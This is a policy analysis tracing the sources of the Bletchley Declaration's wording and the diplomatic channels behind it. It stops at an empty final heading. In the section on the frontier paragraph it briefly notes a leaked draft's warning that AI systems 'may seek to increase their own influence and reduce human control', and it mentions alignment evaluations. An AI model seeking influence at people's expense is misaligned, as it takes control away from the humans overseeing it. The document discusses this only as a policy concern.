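The Bletchley Declaration has ten paragraphs, if the agenda and its two points are counted as one. The opening paragraphs and parts of the paragraphs on cooperation and developing countries draw heavily on phrases that G20 governments had accepted, some in 2019 and others less than eight weeks before the summit. The fourth paragraph, on frontier AI, shares almost no wording with any OECD, G20 or G7 text.

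The UK government published the final text as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Bloomberg saw an earlier draft, dated 16 October. Milligan and Deutsch (2023) quoted several sentences from it in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* and reported that officials hoped to settle the wording by 25 October. Sunak's advisers travelled to China, the EU and the United States while working on the text, according to Computing's *Government trying to formalise AI risks before November summit*.

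Several earlier texts could have supplied the phrases. Two date from Japan's G20 presidency in June 2019: the G20 (2019) ministers' statement from Tsukuba and the G20 (2019) leaders' declaration from Osaka. Three more came from the G7 and G20 in 2023: the G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2023), agreed at Takasaki in April; the G20's *Outcome Document and Chair's Statement* (2023), agreed by digital ministers at Bengaluru in August; and the G20 (2023) leaders' declaration from New Delhi in September. The other main candidates are the UNESCO (2021) recommendation on the ethics of AI, EU texts, and the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, dated 20 October. For the wording on frontier AI, the obvious place to look is the British government's own papers for the summit.

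The table gives the earliest and the nearest match among these texts. "None" means that no OECD, G20 or G7 text has similar wording.

| Paragraph | Bletchley Declaration | Earliest match | Nearest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible" | OECD, May 2019: "human-centric approach to trustworthy AI" | G7, Takasaki: "human-centric and trustworthy AI" |
| 1 | "inclusive economic growth, sustainable development and innovation" | OECD, May 2019: "inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being" | G20, Tsukuba: "promote inclusive economic growth" |
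| 1 | "foster public trust and confidence in AI systems" | G20, Tsukuba, with "technologies" for "systems" | G20, Osaka, as at Tsukuba |
| 2 | AI for the Sustainable Development Goals | G20, Tsukuba | G20, New Delhi |
| 2, 10 | "for good and for all" | G20, New Delhi | The same |
| 3 | List from human rights to data protection | OECD, May 2019, for several items | G20, New Delhi, for the whole list |
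| 4 | Definition of the frontier | None | British papers for the summit |
| 4 | "alignment with human intent" | None | None |
| 4 | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | None | Draft of 16 October |
| 5 | "pro-innovation" approach | G20, New Delhi | The same |
| 5 | "classifications and categorisations of risk" | G7, Takasaki: "risk-based" policies | China, October 2023: "tiered and category-based management" |
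| 5 | "common principles and codes of conduct" | G20, Tsukuba: "common values and principles" | G7, September 2023: guiding principles and a code |
| 6 | "bridging the digital divide" | G20, Tsukuba | G20, New Delhi: "bridging the existing digital divides" |
| 6 | "development-orientated approaches" | G20, Bengaluru: "development-oriented" | The same |
| 7 | "context-appropriate transparency and accountability" | OECD, May 2019: "appropriate to the context" | Draft of 16 October |
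| 8 | "evaluation metrics, tools for safety testing" | None | Draft of 16 October |
| 9 | A network for research on frontier AI safety | None | None |

### The New Delhi paragraph

The closest match is in the third paragraph. At New Delhi, G20 leaders had listed the subjects that governments must address if people are to develop and use AI responsibly. The list starts with "the protection of human rights" and continues through transparency and explainability, fairness, accountability, regulation, safety and human oversight to privacy and data protection. The Bletchley text has the same items in the same order, including a run of 16 identical words. Coincidence is very unlikely because both lists include "regulation" and "ethics", which are broad subjects rather than qualities that an AI system should have, and which fit awkwardly among the other items. The only real change is from "biases"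 to "bias mitigation", which is arguably worse, since governments need to address the biases, not their mitigation.

The sentence containing the list also points to an earlier text. The countries at Bletchley welcomed "the recognition that" these subjects need attention, which implies that someone had already recognised the need.

The strongest alternative source is UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. Its ten principles include transparency and explainability, human oversight, and privacy and data protection, but they come in a different order and include others, such as sustainability and literacy, that are missing from the Bletchley list. China's initiative covers many of the same topics in different words, such as "personal privacy and data security". UNESCO may still have influenced the G20's list. The OECD Recommendation of 2019 did not mention human oversight,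 so the G20's negotiators must have found that item elsewhere, perhaps in UNESCO's text or in the EU's, where it was also prominent. The G20 version suited the British hosts better because both China and the United States had accepted it, whereas the United States was not a member of UNESCO in 2021.

The fifth paragraph contains a second long match. In New Delhi the G20 leaders said they "will pursue a pro-innovation regulatory/governance approach" that maximises AI's benefits and takes its risks into account. Thirteen consecutive words of this commitment reappear in the Bletchley Declaration, in British spelling. The drafters removed the slash and weakened the commitment, recognising only that countries "should consider the importance" of such an approach. They also changed risks "associated with the use of AI" to risks "associated with AI". They may only have wanted a shorter sentence,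 but the new wording also covers the risks of a model that nobody has used yet.

The term "pro-innovation" may have come from the British government, which used it in the title of its March 2023 white paper on AI regulation. Britain negotiated in New Delhi as a G20 member, so the term could have passed from the white paper into the G20 declaration and from there into the Bletchley Declaration.

The heading of the New Delhi paragraph, "Harnessing Artificial Intelligence (AI) Responsibly for Good and for All", also influenced the wording of the Bletchley Declaration, whose last paragraph expresses the hope that the benefits of AI "can be harnessed responsibly for good and for all".

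### From the OECD to Bletchley through the G20

In New Delhi the leaders also reaffirmed their commitment to the G20 AI Principles of 2019. In the G20 (2019) annex containing these principles, the G20 "supports" the OECD's five principles for trustworthy AI but only "takes note of" its recommendations to governments. Much of the New Delhi list comes from the five principles that the G20 supported. "Transparency and explainability" is the heading of one, "privacy and data protection" appears word for word in another, and fairness, safety and accountability are all in the headings.

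OECD vocabulary reached Bletchley through the G20, whose members include China, India and Saudi Arabia. None of those three had adhered to the OECD Recommendation. Fifteen of the 28 countries at Bletchley, and the EU, had agreed to the G20's New Delhi text. Several of the other 13, such as Singapore and Ukraine, knew the vocabulary because they had adhered to the Recommendation.

The path is less direct than the reaffirmation suggests. The New Delhi paragraph omits the word "trustworthy", and its list leaves out the OECD's "robustness" and "security". The text that the G20 digital ministers agreed at Bengaluru three weeks earlier has no section on AI and mentions it as a topic for Brazil's coming presidency. The leaders' negotiators therefore either wrote the list in those three weeks or took it from a separate discussion.

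New Delhi's wording was also easy for governments to accept. The G20 Research Group, which checks whether members keep their summit promises, scored all 20 as fully compliant with the New Delhi commitment on AI. Full compliance by governments as different as those of China, Russia and the United States suggests that the commitment required little of them. This made the text useful to a host who needed wording that nobody would want to renegotiate.

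### Older phrases in the opening paragraph

Part of the Bletchley Declaration's first paragraph repeats G20 wording from 2019. G20 ministers at Tsukuba introduced the AI principles with the aim "to foster public trust and confidence in AI technologies" and fully realise their potential, and G20 leaders repeated this in Osaka 20 days later. Bletchley changes only "technologies" to "systems", the OECD's usual term, and the second "and" to "to". The New Delhi declaration does not contain the phrase, so the drafters must have taken it from the 2019 texts or a later text that repeated it. They used it in a sentence welcoming "the international community's efforts so far".

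The same sentence contains the phrase "inclusive economic growth, sustainable development and innovation". This looks like the heading of the OECD's first principle with "well-being" replaced by "innovation", perhaps because the declaration already mentions human wellbeing in its first line. The word "economic" matches the Tsukuba statement, in which ministers recognised that AI can "promote inclusive economic growth". The evidence is weaker here than for public trust, because G7 ministers also used "inclusive economic growth" at Takasaki and "sustainable development" is in almost every UN text. China's initiative and UNESCO's principles both refer to sustainability, but neither has the combination.

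The phrase "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible" has no single source. All three words are in the OECD Recommendation, which refers to "responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI" and to a human-centric approach. The nearest version is from Takasaki, where the G7 ministers promised to promote "human-centric and trustworthy AI based on the OECD AI Principles". The EU also has a good claim, since its expert group was already writing about trustworthy AI in 2019. Agence Europe's *G20 countries support digital framework focused on people*, a report on the Tsukuba meeting, described the G20 as following the example of both the EU and the OECD. China is a less likely source, because its initiative, which uses "people-centered" and "trustworthy", came out after the draft of 16 October, which already contained all three words.

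The link to the G7 is easier to see in that draft than in the final text. The draft read "For the common good, AI must be designed, developed, deployed, and used" in a way that is human-centric, safe, trustworthy and responsible. On 7 September the G7 ministers had promised an environment in which trustworthy AI systems are "designed, developed and deployed for the common good". In the final version "the common good" became "the good of all", "must" became "should", and safety moved into its own clause. This left two overlapping phrases side by side, "in a manner that is safe" and "in such a way as to be" human-centric, trustworthy and responsible. Hardly anyone would write this from scratch, so it was probably a compromise between people who wanted to give safety more prominence and people who wanted to keep the rest.

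The paragraph omits the OECD Recommendation's reference to "democratic values", which G7 ministers also insisted on at Takasaki. The Recommendation pairs those values with human rights, whereas Bletchley uses a standard UN phrase, "human rights and fundamental freedoms". The need for China's signature only partly explains the omission. The G20, which includes China, kept the OECD's reference to democratic values in its 2019 annex, and China's own initiative lists democracy among "humanity's common values". China could probably have accepted some mention of democracy, though perhaps not in a text that other governments would use to distinguish themselves from China.

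### Earlier bodies without their names

The declaration refers five times, with small variations, to existing international fora "and other relevant initiatives", but it does not name the OECD, the G20, the G7, the Global Partnership on AI or UNESCO. The United Nations appears only in the title of the Sustainable Development Goals.

Naming one of these bodies would have raised the question of whether to name the others. China belongs to neither the OECD nor the G7, and in its initiative it had just supported talks "within the United Nations framework" on an institution to govern AI. Because the phrase was vague, each government could take it to mean the body it preferred. The OECD had used similarly vague wording in 2019, when its preamble mentioned AI work in "other international governmental and non-governmental fora".

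The declaration's phrase "common principles and codes of conduct" comes closest to identifying a particular process, the G7's Hiroshima Process. The G7 leaders had welcomed a set of guiding principles and a code of conduct two days before the declaration, as the G7's *Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework* records. Other possible sources fit less well. The OECD and UNESCO had principles but no code for AI developers, and China wanted "ethical guidelines". The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act provided for voluntary codes of conduct, but mainly for systems that were not high-risk.

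The phrase is therefore best read as a reference to the Hiroshima process rather than a quotation from it. It committed the other countries to very little, since they only noted "the relevance of cooperation, where appropriate", on such approaches, and the plural "codes" left room for national ones. The declaration also contains none of the code's distinctive language on weapons or self-replication. It mentions "cybersecurity and biotechnology", whereas the code lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Both texts deal with dangerous capabilities, but there is no reason in the wording to think that the British drafters worked from the G7's list.

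The sentence that allows countries to make "classifications and categorisations of risk" is harder to trace. China's initiative, published while negotiators were settling the declaration, calls for testing based on risk levels and for "tiered and category-based management". The EU also had reason to want such a sentence, because its AI Act sorts systems by risk, and Milligan and Deutsch reported that the EU wanted any agreed approach to fit its legislation. ChinaTalk's *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance* describes the Chinese proposal as consistent with what the United States, Britain and the EU had suggested. The sentence could have come from either the EU or China, and both could support it. The phrase "applicable legal frameworks" in the same sentence is G20 language and appears repeatedly in the Bengaluru text.

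The declaration's sixth paragraph combines phrases about poorer countries from several G20 meetings. Ministers at Tsukuba referred to the digital divide and to "AI capacity building", and those at Bengaluru wanted a "development-oriented and human-centric approach". China also asked for help for developing countries in October, but the G20 had used most of these terms first. The paragraph's opening draws on a UK source. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) says that governments, academics, companies and civil society groups "need to work together". The declaration says "will need to work together" and adds international fora to the list.

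### Wording without a precedent

The declaration defines the frontier of AI as highly capable general-purpose models, including foundation models, that could perform many kinds of task and that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Norton Rose Fulbright's *Informative preparatory papers on state of frontier AI and potential safety risks* (2023), a law firm's briefing, quotes the British government's pre-summit definition, which ends with the same 11 words. The government had taken the term "frontier AI" from researchers and companies. None of the candidate OECD, G20 or G7 texts defines a class of systems in this way. The Hiroshima code's phrase "most advanced AI systems" is similar in meaning but worded differently.

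At Bletchley, the countries added some narrow AI to the definition, provided it "could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". A system that designs proteins but cannot hold a conversation could be frontier AI if it was dangerous enough. The 16 October draft already had this addition in slightly different words. The grammar of the final wording leaves it unclear whether such a system must also match today's most advanced models, and if so, in what respect.

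The sentence on control changed most between the draft and the final text. The table compares the main passages that Milligan and Deutsch quoted from the draft with the final versions.

| Draft, 16 October | Declaration, 1 November |
|---|---|
| "The most significant of these risks arise from" misuse or issues of control | "Substantial risks may arise from" them |
| AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
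| "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
| "potentially dangerous capabilities" | "potentially harmful capabilities" |
| "clear evaluation metrics" | "appropriate evaluation metrics" |

The draft described a specific danger, an AI system that tries to gain influence at the expense of people. "Alignment with human intent" is more abstract and broader. For example, an agent that deletes a company's records because it misunderstood an instruction is not aligned with human intent, even though it seeks no influence. Governments that doubted AI would ever pursue power probably found the new wording easier to sign, and those that feared it would could still regard that danger as included.

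Japan had already proposed controllability as a principle in 2016. China's initiative also calls for AI that "always remains under human control", but China published it after the draft declaration had raised the danger of reduced human control. None of the earlier texts describes the problem in terms of alignment. The nearer source for the declaration's remark that capabilities are "hard to predict" is the British introduction to the summit, which uses the same phrase. The OECD's 2019 preamble contains a similar warning, that the implications of future AI "may be hard to foresee", but it refers to the uses of AI.

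The declaration kept the draft's word "catastrophic". This is surprising because negotiators removed every use of "dangerous", which appears four times in the quoted parts of the draft. They may have seen catastrophic harm as the point of the summit, and so kept that word while softening the words around it. The OECD principles, the New Delhi paragraph and the Hiroshima code do not describe the possible harm as catastrophic, although the code's item on chain reactions that could harm a whole city comes close in substance.

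The later paragraphs on testing also come mainly from the hosts' draft. The claim that developers of unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety was already in that draft on 16 October. It builds on the OECD Recommendation, which made responsibility depend on an actor's role and ability to act, and on the context, but did not single out the developers of the most capable models.

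### What matching words can prove

Long matches such as the New Delhi list are strong evidence that the drafters worked from the earlier text or a copy of it. The dates support this, because the G20 published its declaration on 9 September, five weeks before Bloomberg's draft. Counting matching words can mislead when the phrases are shorter. "Human rights and fundamental freedoms" has five words, enough to count as borrowing under the test that Peacock and colleagues applied to trade agreements. The phrase appears in the Takasaki, Bengaluru and Bletchley texts, but it has been standard in UN documents for decades, so the match is not evidence of who copied whom.

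Borrowed words can also change meaning. In the third paragraph of the Bletchley Declaration, "safety" comes from the OECD's idea of product safety, by way of the New Delhi declaration, but in the fourth it concerns models that might cause a catastrophe.

The lack of a match is weaker evidence than a match. The G7's "common good" disappeared between October and November, and its earlier inclusion is known only from the leak. Other passages may have lost borrowed wording in the same two weeks. Phrases with no precedent in the candidate texts could also have come from a national paper or a speech.

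Matching wording does not show who proposed it either. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) calls the declaration "a landmark agreement", which describes the result rather than the drafting. Milligan and Deutsch reported what the European Commission wanted but did not attribute any phrase to a particular government. Britain, India, China and a dozen other countries at Bletchley had already agreed to the New Delhi paragraph, and any of them could have suggested reusing it.

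## Negotiating channels: which governments and officials had already worked together

In a negotiating channel, officials with the authority to agree wording meet regularly and exchange drafts, supported by a secretariat. Governments that share one know whom to call and roughly what the others will refuse. If the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI and the G7 had supplied such a channel for Bletchley, most of the 28 signatory countries would have negotiated on AI together before, and the British hosts would have used people or meetings from those bodies.

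The OECD already had a channel for negotiating on AI. According to the OECD, its Digital Policy Committee had drafted the Recommendation and in 2022 set up a Working Party on AI Governance to deal only with AI. The two groups met jointly on 16 October 2023 to approve the new definition of an AI system. The leaked draft of the Bletchley Declaration has the same date, so OECD member governments were working on two AI texts at the same time, in separate negotiations.

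Among the other bodies, the G7 and the G20 had no permanent secretariat, and the Global Partnership on AI was supposed to leave policy to others.

### The 28 countries by earlier membership

Of the 28 countries, 16 were OECD members, five more belonged to the G20, and seven belonged to neither. The table groups the countries by the AI principles they had already accepted. Its sources are the UK government's list of participants, AIhub's May 2019 list of adherents, and the OECD's list of adherents as of December 2023.

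| Countries | Number | Principles already accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, United Kingdom, United States | 16 | OECD Recommendation, as members, May 2019 |
| Brazil | 1 | OECD Recommendation, as a non-member, May 2019 |
| China, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia | 4 | G20 AI Principles only, June 2019 |
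| Singapore, Ukraine | 2 | OECD Recommendation, as non-members, between May 2019 and December 2023 |
| Kenya, Nigeria, Philippines, Rwanda, United Arab Emirates | 5 | Neither |

Nineteen countries were therefore adherents, although Singapore and Ukraine are slightly uncertain because the second list dates from a month after the summit. Saudi Arabia adhered later, as one of ten non-members, according to the Saudi Gazette.

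The OECD's vocabulary was new only to the five countries in the last row, and even they had probably seen most of it elsewhere. The United Arab Emirates had hosted a meeting of the OECD's expert group. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics covers many of the same subjects, and the UK government wrote in its summary of the summit that the recommendation has "the broadest current international applicability".

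Governments that accepted the same principles had not necessarily negotiated with each other. The 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration form 378 pairs. The 16 OECD members among them account for 120 pairs and the 15 G20 members for 105. Ten countries belong to both bodies, so 45 pairs are counted twice. That leaves 180 pairs, slightly under half, in which both countries belong to the OECD or both belong to the G20. Including the Global Partnership raises the share to about half. The governments in the remaining pairs had no regular AI meeting where they would have learned each other's positions.

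As host, Britain could write a draft and discuss it with the other 27 governments one at a time, so not every pair of governments needed to have worked together before. Britain already sat in the OECD or the G20 with 20 of the 27. China shared the G20 with 14 of the countries and none of the four older bodies with the other 13, so it depended more on the host to find out what those 13 wanted.

### Iida, Black and Clifford

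Japan's Yoichi Iida is the best example of an official working in several bodies. He advises the communications ministry and chairs both the OECD's Digital Policy Committee and the Hiroshima process's Friends Group, a wider group of governments that support the G7's texts (Iida, 2025). An official in his position can take an idea from the G7 directly to the committee responsible for the OECD Recommendation. But his slides, prepared for a study meeting on internet governance, list the posts he held in November 2025 and do not connect him with the drafting at Bletchley. Japan's link to the Global Partnership was Yuko Harayama, who heads its Tokyo centre and has spoken at the Friends Group's meetings.

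The OECD secretariat served the Digital Policy Committee, hosted the Global Partnership's secretariat and wrote up the G7's survey, so its staff could compare what governments wanted in all three forums. According to the UK government, participants at Bletchley welcomed the OECD's database of AI policies and its expert group on AI futures as sources of evidence. This role was advisory, and there is no sign that the secretariat handled drafts of the declaration.

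On 10 August 2023 the UK government announced that the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had appointed Jonathan Black and Matt Clifford as his representatives to lead preparations for the Bletchley summit. Black was then a fellow at Oxford University's Blavatnik School of Government. He had previously been deputy national security adviser and Britain's sherpa for both the G7 and the G20 (UKTN, 2023). Clifford ran Entrepreneur First, which invests in people who want to start technology companies, and chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body that funds research.

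Black's career is the strongest personal link between the older bodies and Bletchley. A G20 sherpa negotiates leaders' statements with a Chinese counterpart, and a G7 sherpa learns how far the US, Japan and the European Commission will compromise. But Black had left those posts, and he brought experience and contacts to the summit, not a group of officials who were already meeting.

When the two men were appointed, the summit had no final date or guest list, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *UK "Global AI Summit" Update* (2023), published the same day. It was also unclear who in the government was in charge, what the meeting should produce, how its agenda would fit with allies' work and whether China could take part.

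Formal talks with other countries began in the week of 4 September, 58 days before the Bletchley Declaration, when the UK government published five objectives for the summit. That same week, G7 ministers agreed their draft principles for developers and G20 leaders issued the New Delhi declaration, which gave the British team two new texts to work with. A full draft existed after six weeks, and officials then hoped to settle the wording in nine days.

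Countries agreed the declaration on 1 November, the first day of the summit, so the real bargaining must have happened beforehand. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended that day. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he calls Bletchley "more a conference than a summit" and contrasts it with meetings where exhausted leaders argue over sentences until four in the morning. His account is favourable to the organisers, and he taught at the school where Black was a fellow, but the date of the agreement supports him on this point.

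Sunak's advisers also travelled to China, the EU and the United States, which suggests that Britain negotiated largely through direct contacts. The following week, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee questioned Clifford together with Emran Mian, a director general at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The department's involvement is consistent with a British operation that brought in a former sherpa but did not work through the G7 or the OECD.

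### How China took part

None of the existing channels for detailed work on AI included China. Inviting it was therefore Sunak's decision, which Martin calls "a very big call". Martin presumes, probably correctly, that Sunak obtained American consent. He defends the invitation by arguing that principles without China's signature would not be global, and that excluding China would not slow its development of AI.

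China sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice-minister of science and technology, who called for countries to work together against the unintended harms of frontier AI. He also attended closed meetings of government leaders on the second day, according to *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), though nobody acknowledged this publicly at the time. The secrecy suggests that some attendees were more comfortable talking to China in private than in public.

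China was not asked to join the smaller group that, on 2 November, supported a plan for governments to help test new AI models before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU, along with leading AI companies. Martin calls these governments a "western subset", though that hardly describes Japan, South Korea or Singapore. All ten countries had adhered to the OECD Recommendation, and seven of them made up the G7. Countries that had already worked together were therefore much more prominent in this narrower, more practical agreement than in the declaration.

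Britain also acknowledged China's Global AI Governance Initiative. The chair's summary, which did not need every participant's approval, lists it among the projects that participants had raised, alongside a South Korean proposal and the African Union's work on a continental strategy. According to the same passage, many participants agreed that frontier AI required them to "look beyond traditional groupings" and work with countries whose interests differed from their own.

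### Hiroshima and Bletchley in the same week

The G7 probably timed its code to come out just before Britain's summit. Britain had announced the dates by early September, and the G7 had given its ministers until the end of the year to finish their work. The leaders released the code two months before that deadline, after a public survey that lasted only a week. Such a short survey is hard to explain unless officials wanted to publish before the summit.

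Martin makes a similar argument about the United States, which issued its executive order on AI on the same day as the code. Martin thinks the summit forced the US government to act, because bureaucracies need deadlines. Some newspapers wrote instead that the United States had upstaged Sunak. The order must have taken months to prepare, so the summit can explain its date better than its contents.

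A shared change of wording suggests that the two sets of drafters may have seen each other's work. The British draft of 16 October added "used" to the G7 ministers' phrase about designing, developing and deploying AI for the common good, and the *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023) made the same addition. Any drafter could have made this change, so the match proves little by itself, but Britain was negotiating both texts at the time.

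The G7 leaders looked forward to the British summit but gave it no task in the Hiroshima process. They told their ministers to consult governments outside the group, including those of developing countries.

British officials presented the summit as a complement to this work. The UK government's introductory paper said that Bletchley would concentrate on misuse and loss of control at the frontier, and leave misinformation, discrimination and mass automation to "existing international processes" and national policy. This left the G7 and the OECD a broad agenda and gave Britain a subject that neither was leading on. The Japan Times (2023) reported that the Japanese prime minister, Fumio Kishida, joined the summit by video and referred to the G7's statement. According to the chair's summary, participants expected the Hiroshima code to become a baseline for developers of the most advanced models.

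When Britain announced the summit in June 2023, critics complained that it added another forum to an already crowded field, according to Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023). Chatham House accepted the need to coordinate with the Global Partnership in particular, but thought the focus on frontier AI made the summit distinct. After the event, *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, described Hiroshima and Bletchley as the two most prominent international dialogues on AI.

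The clearer rivalry was between Britain and the United States. On 26 October, Sunak had announced what he called the world's first AI safety institute. On 1 November, during the summit, Vice President Kamala Harris announced an American one in a speech at the US embassy in London. Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) concluded that Washington did not want to cede much leadership to Britain. The two governments were competing over prestige and over who would test the models, which does not show that G7 governments saw Bletchley as a threat to the Hiroshima code.

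### The Friends Group

Kishida launched the Hiroshima process's Friends Group at an OECD ministerial meeting on 2 May 2024. It let governments outside the G7 support the Hiroshima texts without signing a treaty. About 40 countries and regions sent senior officials to its first in-person meeting, in Tokyo in February 2025. By that October it had 58 members, including at least 21 of the 28 countries from Bletchley, but not China. The Bletchley countries that joined included India and Indonesia, which had not adhered to the OECD Recommendation in 2023, and Kenya, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, which had accepted neither the OECD's principles nor the G20's.

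The group met in Tokyo again on 15 and 16 March 2026, with the OECD and the World Bank as co-hosts. *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, puts the membership at 66, but only 34 members attended, fewer than the year before. Nine countries sent ministers, and Brazil came as an observer. The opening message was from Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi, who had asked the G7 to discuss AI principles ten years earlier, when she was communications minister.

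The meeting produced an action plan for the following year. Japan's outline, *「広島AIプロセス・フレンズグループ アクションプラン2026」の概要* ("Outline of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group Action Plan 2026"), lists voluntary activities for members and companies. The OECD, the Japanese ministry and Thailand's foreign ministry will hold workshops on the OECD principles and on reporting under the Hiroshima code. Singapore and Japan will study how national frameworks fit together, and the World Bank will offer courses for officials and AI workers.

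The Friends Group has a convenor, regular meetings and many officials, but it has not negotiated a new set of obligations. It is better suited to explaining the Hiroshima texts and gathering support for them, which was the purpose Kishida gave it.

### Later summits and the weakening of the older groups

The Bletchley summit became the first in a series, and Britain and South Korea held the next one in May 2024. Leaders there agreed *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by the Australian government, which names the UN, G7, G20, OECD, Council of Europe and Global Partnership, and acknowledges the Friends Group. The Bletchley Declaration had named none of these bodies as a forum for work on AI. Naming them was easier in Seoul because the leaders represented the same ten countries and the EU that had supported the testing plan, without China. A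 wider group of governments agreed a separate ministerial statement, which Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation (2024) reported joining.

New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024. France hosted the third summit in Paris in February 2025, where Britain and the United States declined to sign the final statement. India hosted the fourth, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. Unlike Britain, the first host, India belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD, and by then "safety" was no longer in the summit's title. Because each host can choose the agenda, governments have kept meeting but have not stayed focused on safety, the subject for which Britain convened the first summit.

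The older groups also became less dependable. At their summit in Canada in June 2025, G7 leaders issued short statements on separate subjects instead of a full communiqué. According to Iida's slides, the AI statement covered its use in public services, small businesses, energy and partnerships with developing countries. The Hiroshima process appeared mainly as a way to build trust among businesses and consumers. In September 2025 the G20's digital ministers could not issue a joint declaration on AI because the United States and others objected, so South Africa published a chair's statement. By then, Britain could not have relied on the G20 for agreed language as it had at Bletchley.

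### Speed and exclusion

The G7 and the OECD wrote their texts on AI without most of the world. Egypt was the only African country among the 46 adherents to the OECD Recommendation in December 2023, and the G7 has no African, Latin American or South Asian member. Governments outside these groups could comment on the rules or adopt them later but had no vote on the wording. Martin warns that countries such as Nigeria, Brazil and India will not simply accept the results of what risks looking like "an Anglo-American discussion". The objection is about enforcement as well as fairness, because a government that had no part in writing a rule has less reason to enforce it.

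An official who knew several of the dialogues gave CSIS the usual defence of agreeing principles among like-minded allies first and bringing in other countries later. The official said binding international rules were unlikely in the near future, so the Hiroshima code was meant to provide basic principles and a common language. Chatham House likewise sees a trade-off between including everyone and moving quickly. It considers this trade-off especially sharp for frontier AI, because only a few countries can build it but its risks may reach every country.

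Small groups were not always faster. The seven G7 countries and the EU took 163 days from the Hiroshima summit to the code, whereas Britain obtained 28 signatures 58 days after formal talks began. The larger group was no slower even if one counts from the announcement of Britain's summit in June. Even the UN General Assembly had adopted a resolution on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development by March 2024, and did so by consensus, according to the *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024).

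Smaller groups agreed on more detail. The Hiroshima code lists eleven actions and names specific risks to test for, while the Bletchley Declaration mostly promises cooperation. When the hosts at Bletchley sought support for testing models before release, they got it from the EU and only ten of the 28 countries. If the aim was to tell developers what to do, starting with a few similar governments was probably the only realistic course in 2023.

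This approach works less well as the group widens. The G7 had already settled the code before Kenya or Malaysia joined the Friends Group, and the 2026 action plan offers members workshops on how to apply the existing texts. The G7 leaders did promise in October 2023 to review the code with wider consultation. The Friends Group cannot amend the code itself, so whether newer members can change it will depend on how the G7 uses that review.

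## Frontier risk: what the earlier processes provided and what they lacked

The G20 and the OECD supplied much of the wording of the Bletchley Declaration, but its paragraph on frontier AI uses terms that AI companies and researchers had put together in the preceding six months. The researchers also proposed what governments should do about the most capable models. Their proposals can be used to judge how far the OECD Recommendation, the Hiroshima code and the declaration equipped a government to act.

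### Companies, researchers and the word "frontier"

In October 2023 Jack Stilgoe, an advocate of responsible AI who took part in the summit, complained that OpenAI had coined the term "frontier AI" and that the British government had let the industry set the agenda. Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023), a blog post on the history of the term, found examples from 2018, several of them in Chinese news reports. One described China's plans to train experts for "frontier AI-related science issues". In these reports "frontier" meant advanced and did not suggest danger.

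Two research papers brought the concern about dangerous capabilities into the discussion. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (May 2023), Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues argued that developers must be able to find out whether a model has dangerous capabilities and whether it is inclined to use them for harm. They called the tests for inclination "alignment evaluations". The written contribution to the OECD's expert meeting at the end of that month used the same pair of terms, so the researchers' vocabulary had already reached the OECD.

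In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) defined frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Seven of its 24 authors had also worked on the May paper, and eight were affiliated with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or the research lab of the AI company Cohere. The definition used "could" because many of the proposed precautions would be taken before anyone knows what a model can do. The paper left out narrow models, such as one that searches for toxic compounds, arguing that more targeted rules would suit them better.

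Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI used a different criterion when they founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, on 26 July. The Forum was for models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models", a definition that compares models with one another and does not mention danger. The White House commitments had used a similar criterion five days earlier.

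The British government used both definitions in turn. In April it had announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which it had renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce by September. It explained the new name with a definition from a July blog post by Anderljung and two co-authors, which referred to capabilities "sufficient to severely threaten public safety and global security". Its discussion paper *Frontier AI*, published a week before the summit, dropped the reference to danger and covered general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. The Forum's definition was similar but lacked the words "match or". Read literally, it applied only to future models, since no existing model can exceed the most advanced existing ones. The British definition also covered the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard.

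Stilgoe was therefore wrong about who coined the term, but right that companies had a large part in defining it. Companies were not the only influence on the discussion paper. Eight outside experts commented on it, including Yoshua Bengio, Paul Christiano and Sara Hooker, who had each helped write one of the two research papers, and Arvind Narayanan, a well-known sceptic about catastrophic risk.

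### What a government would need in order to act

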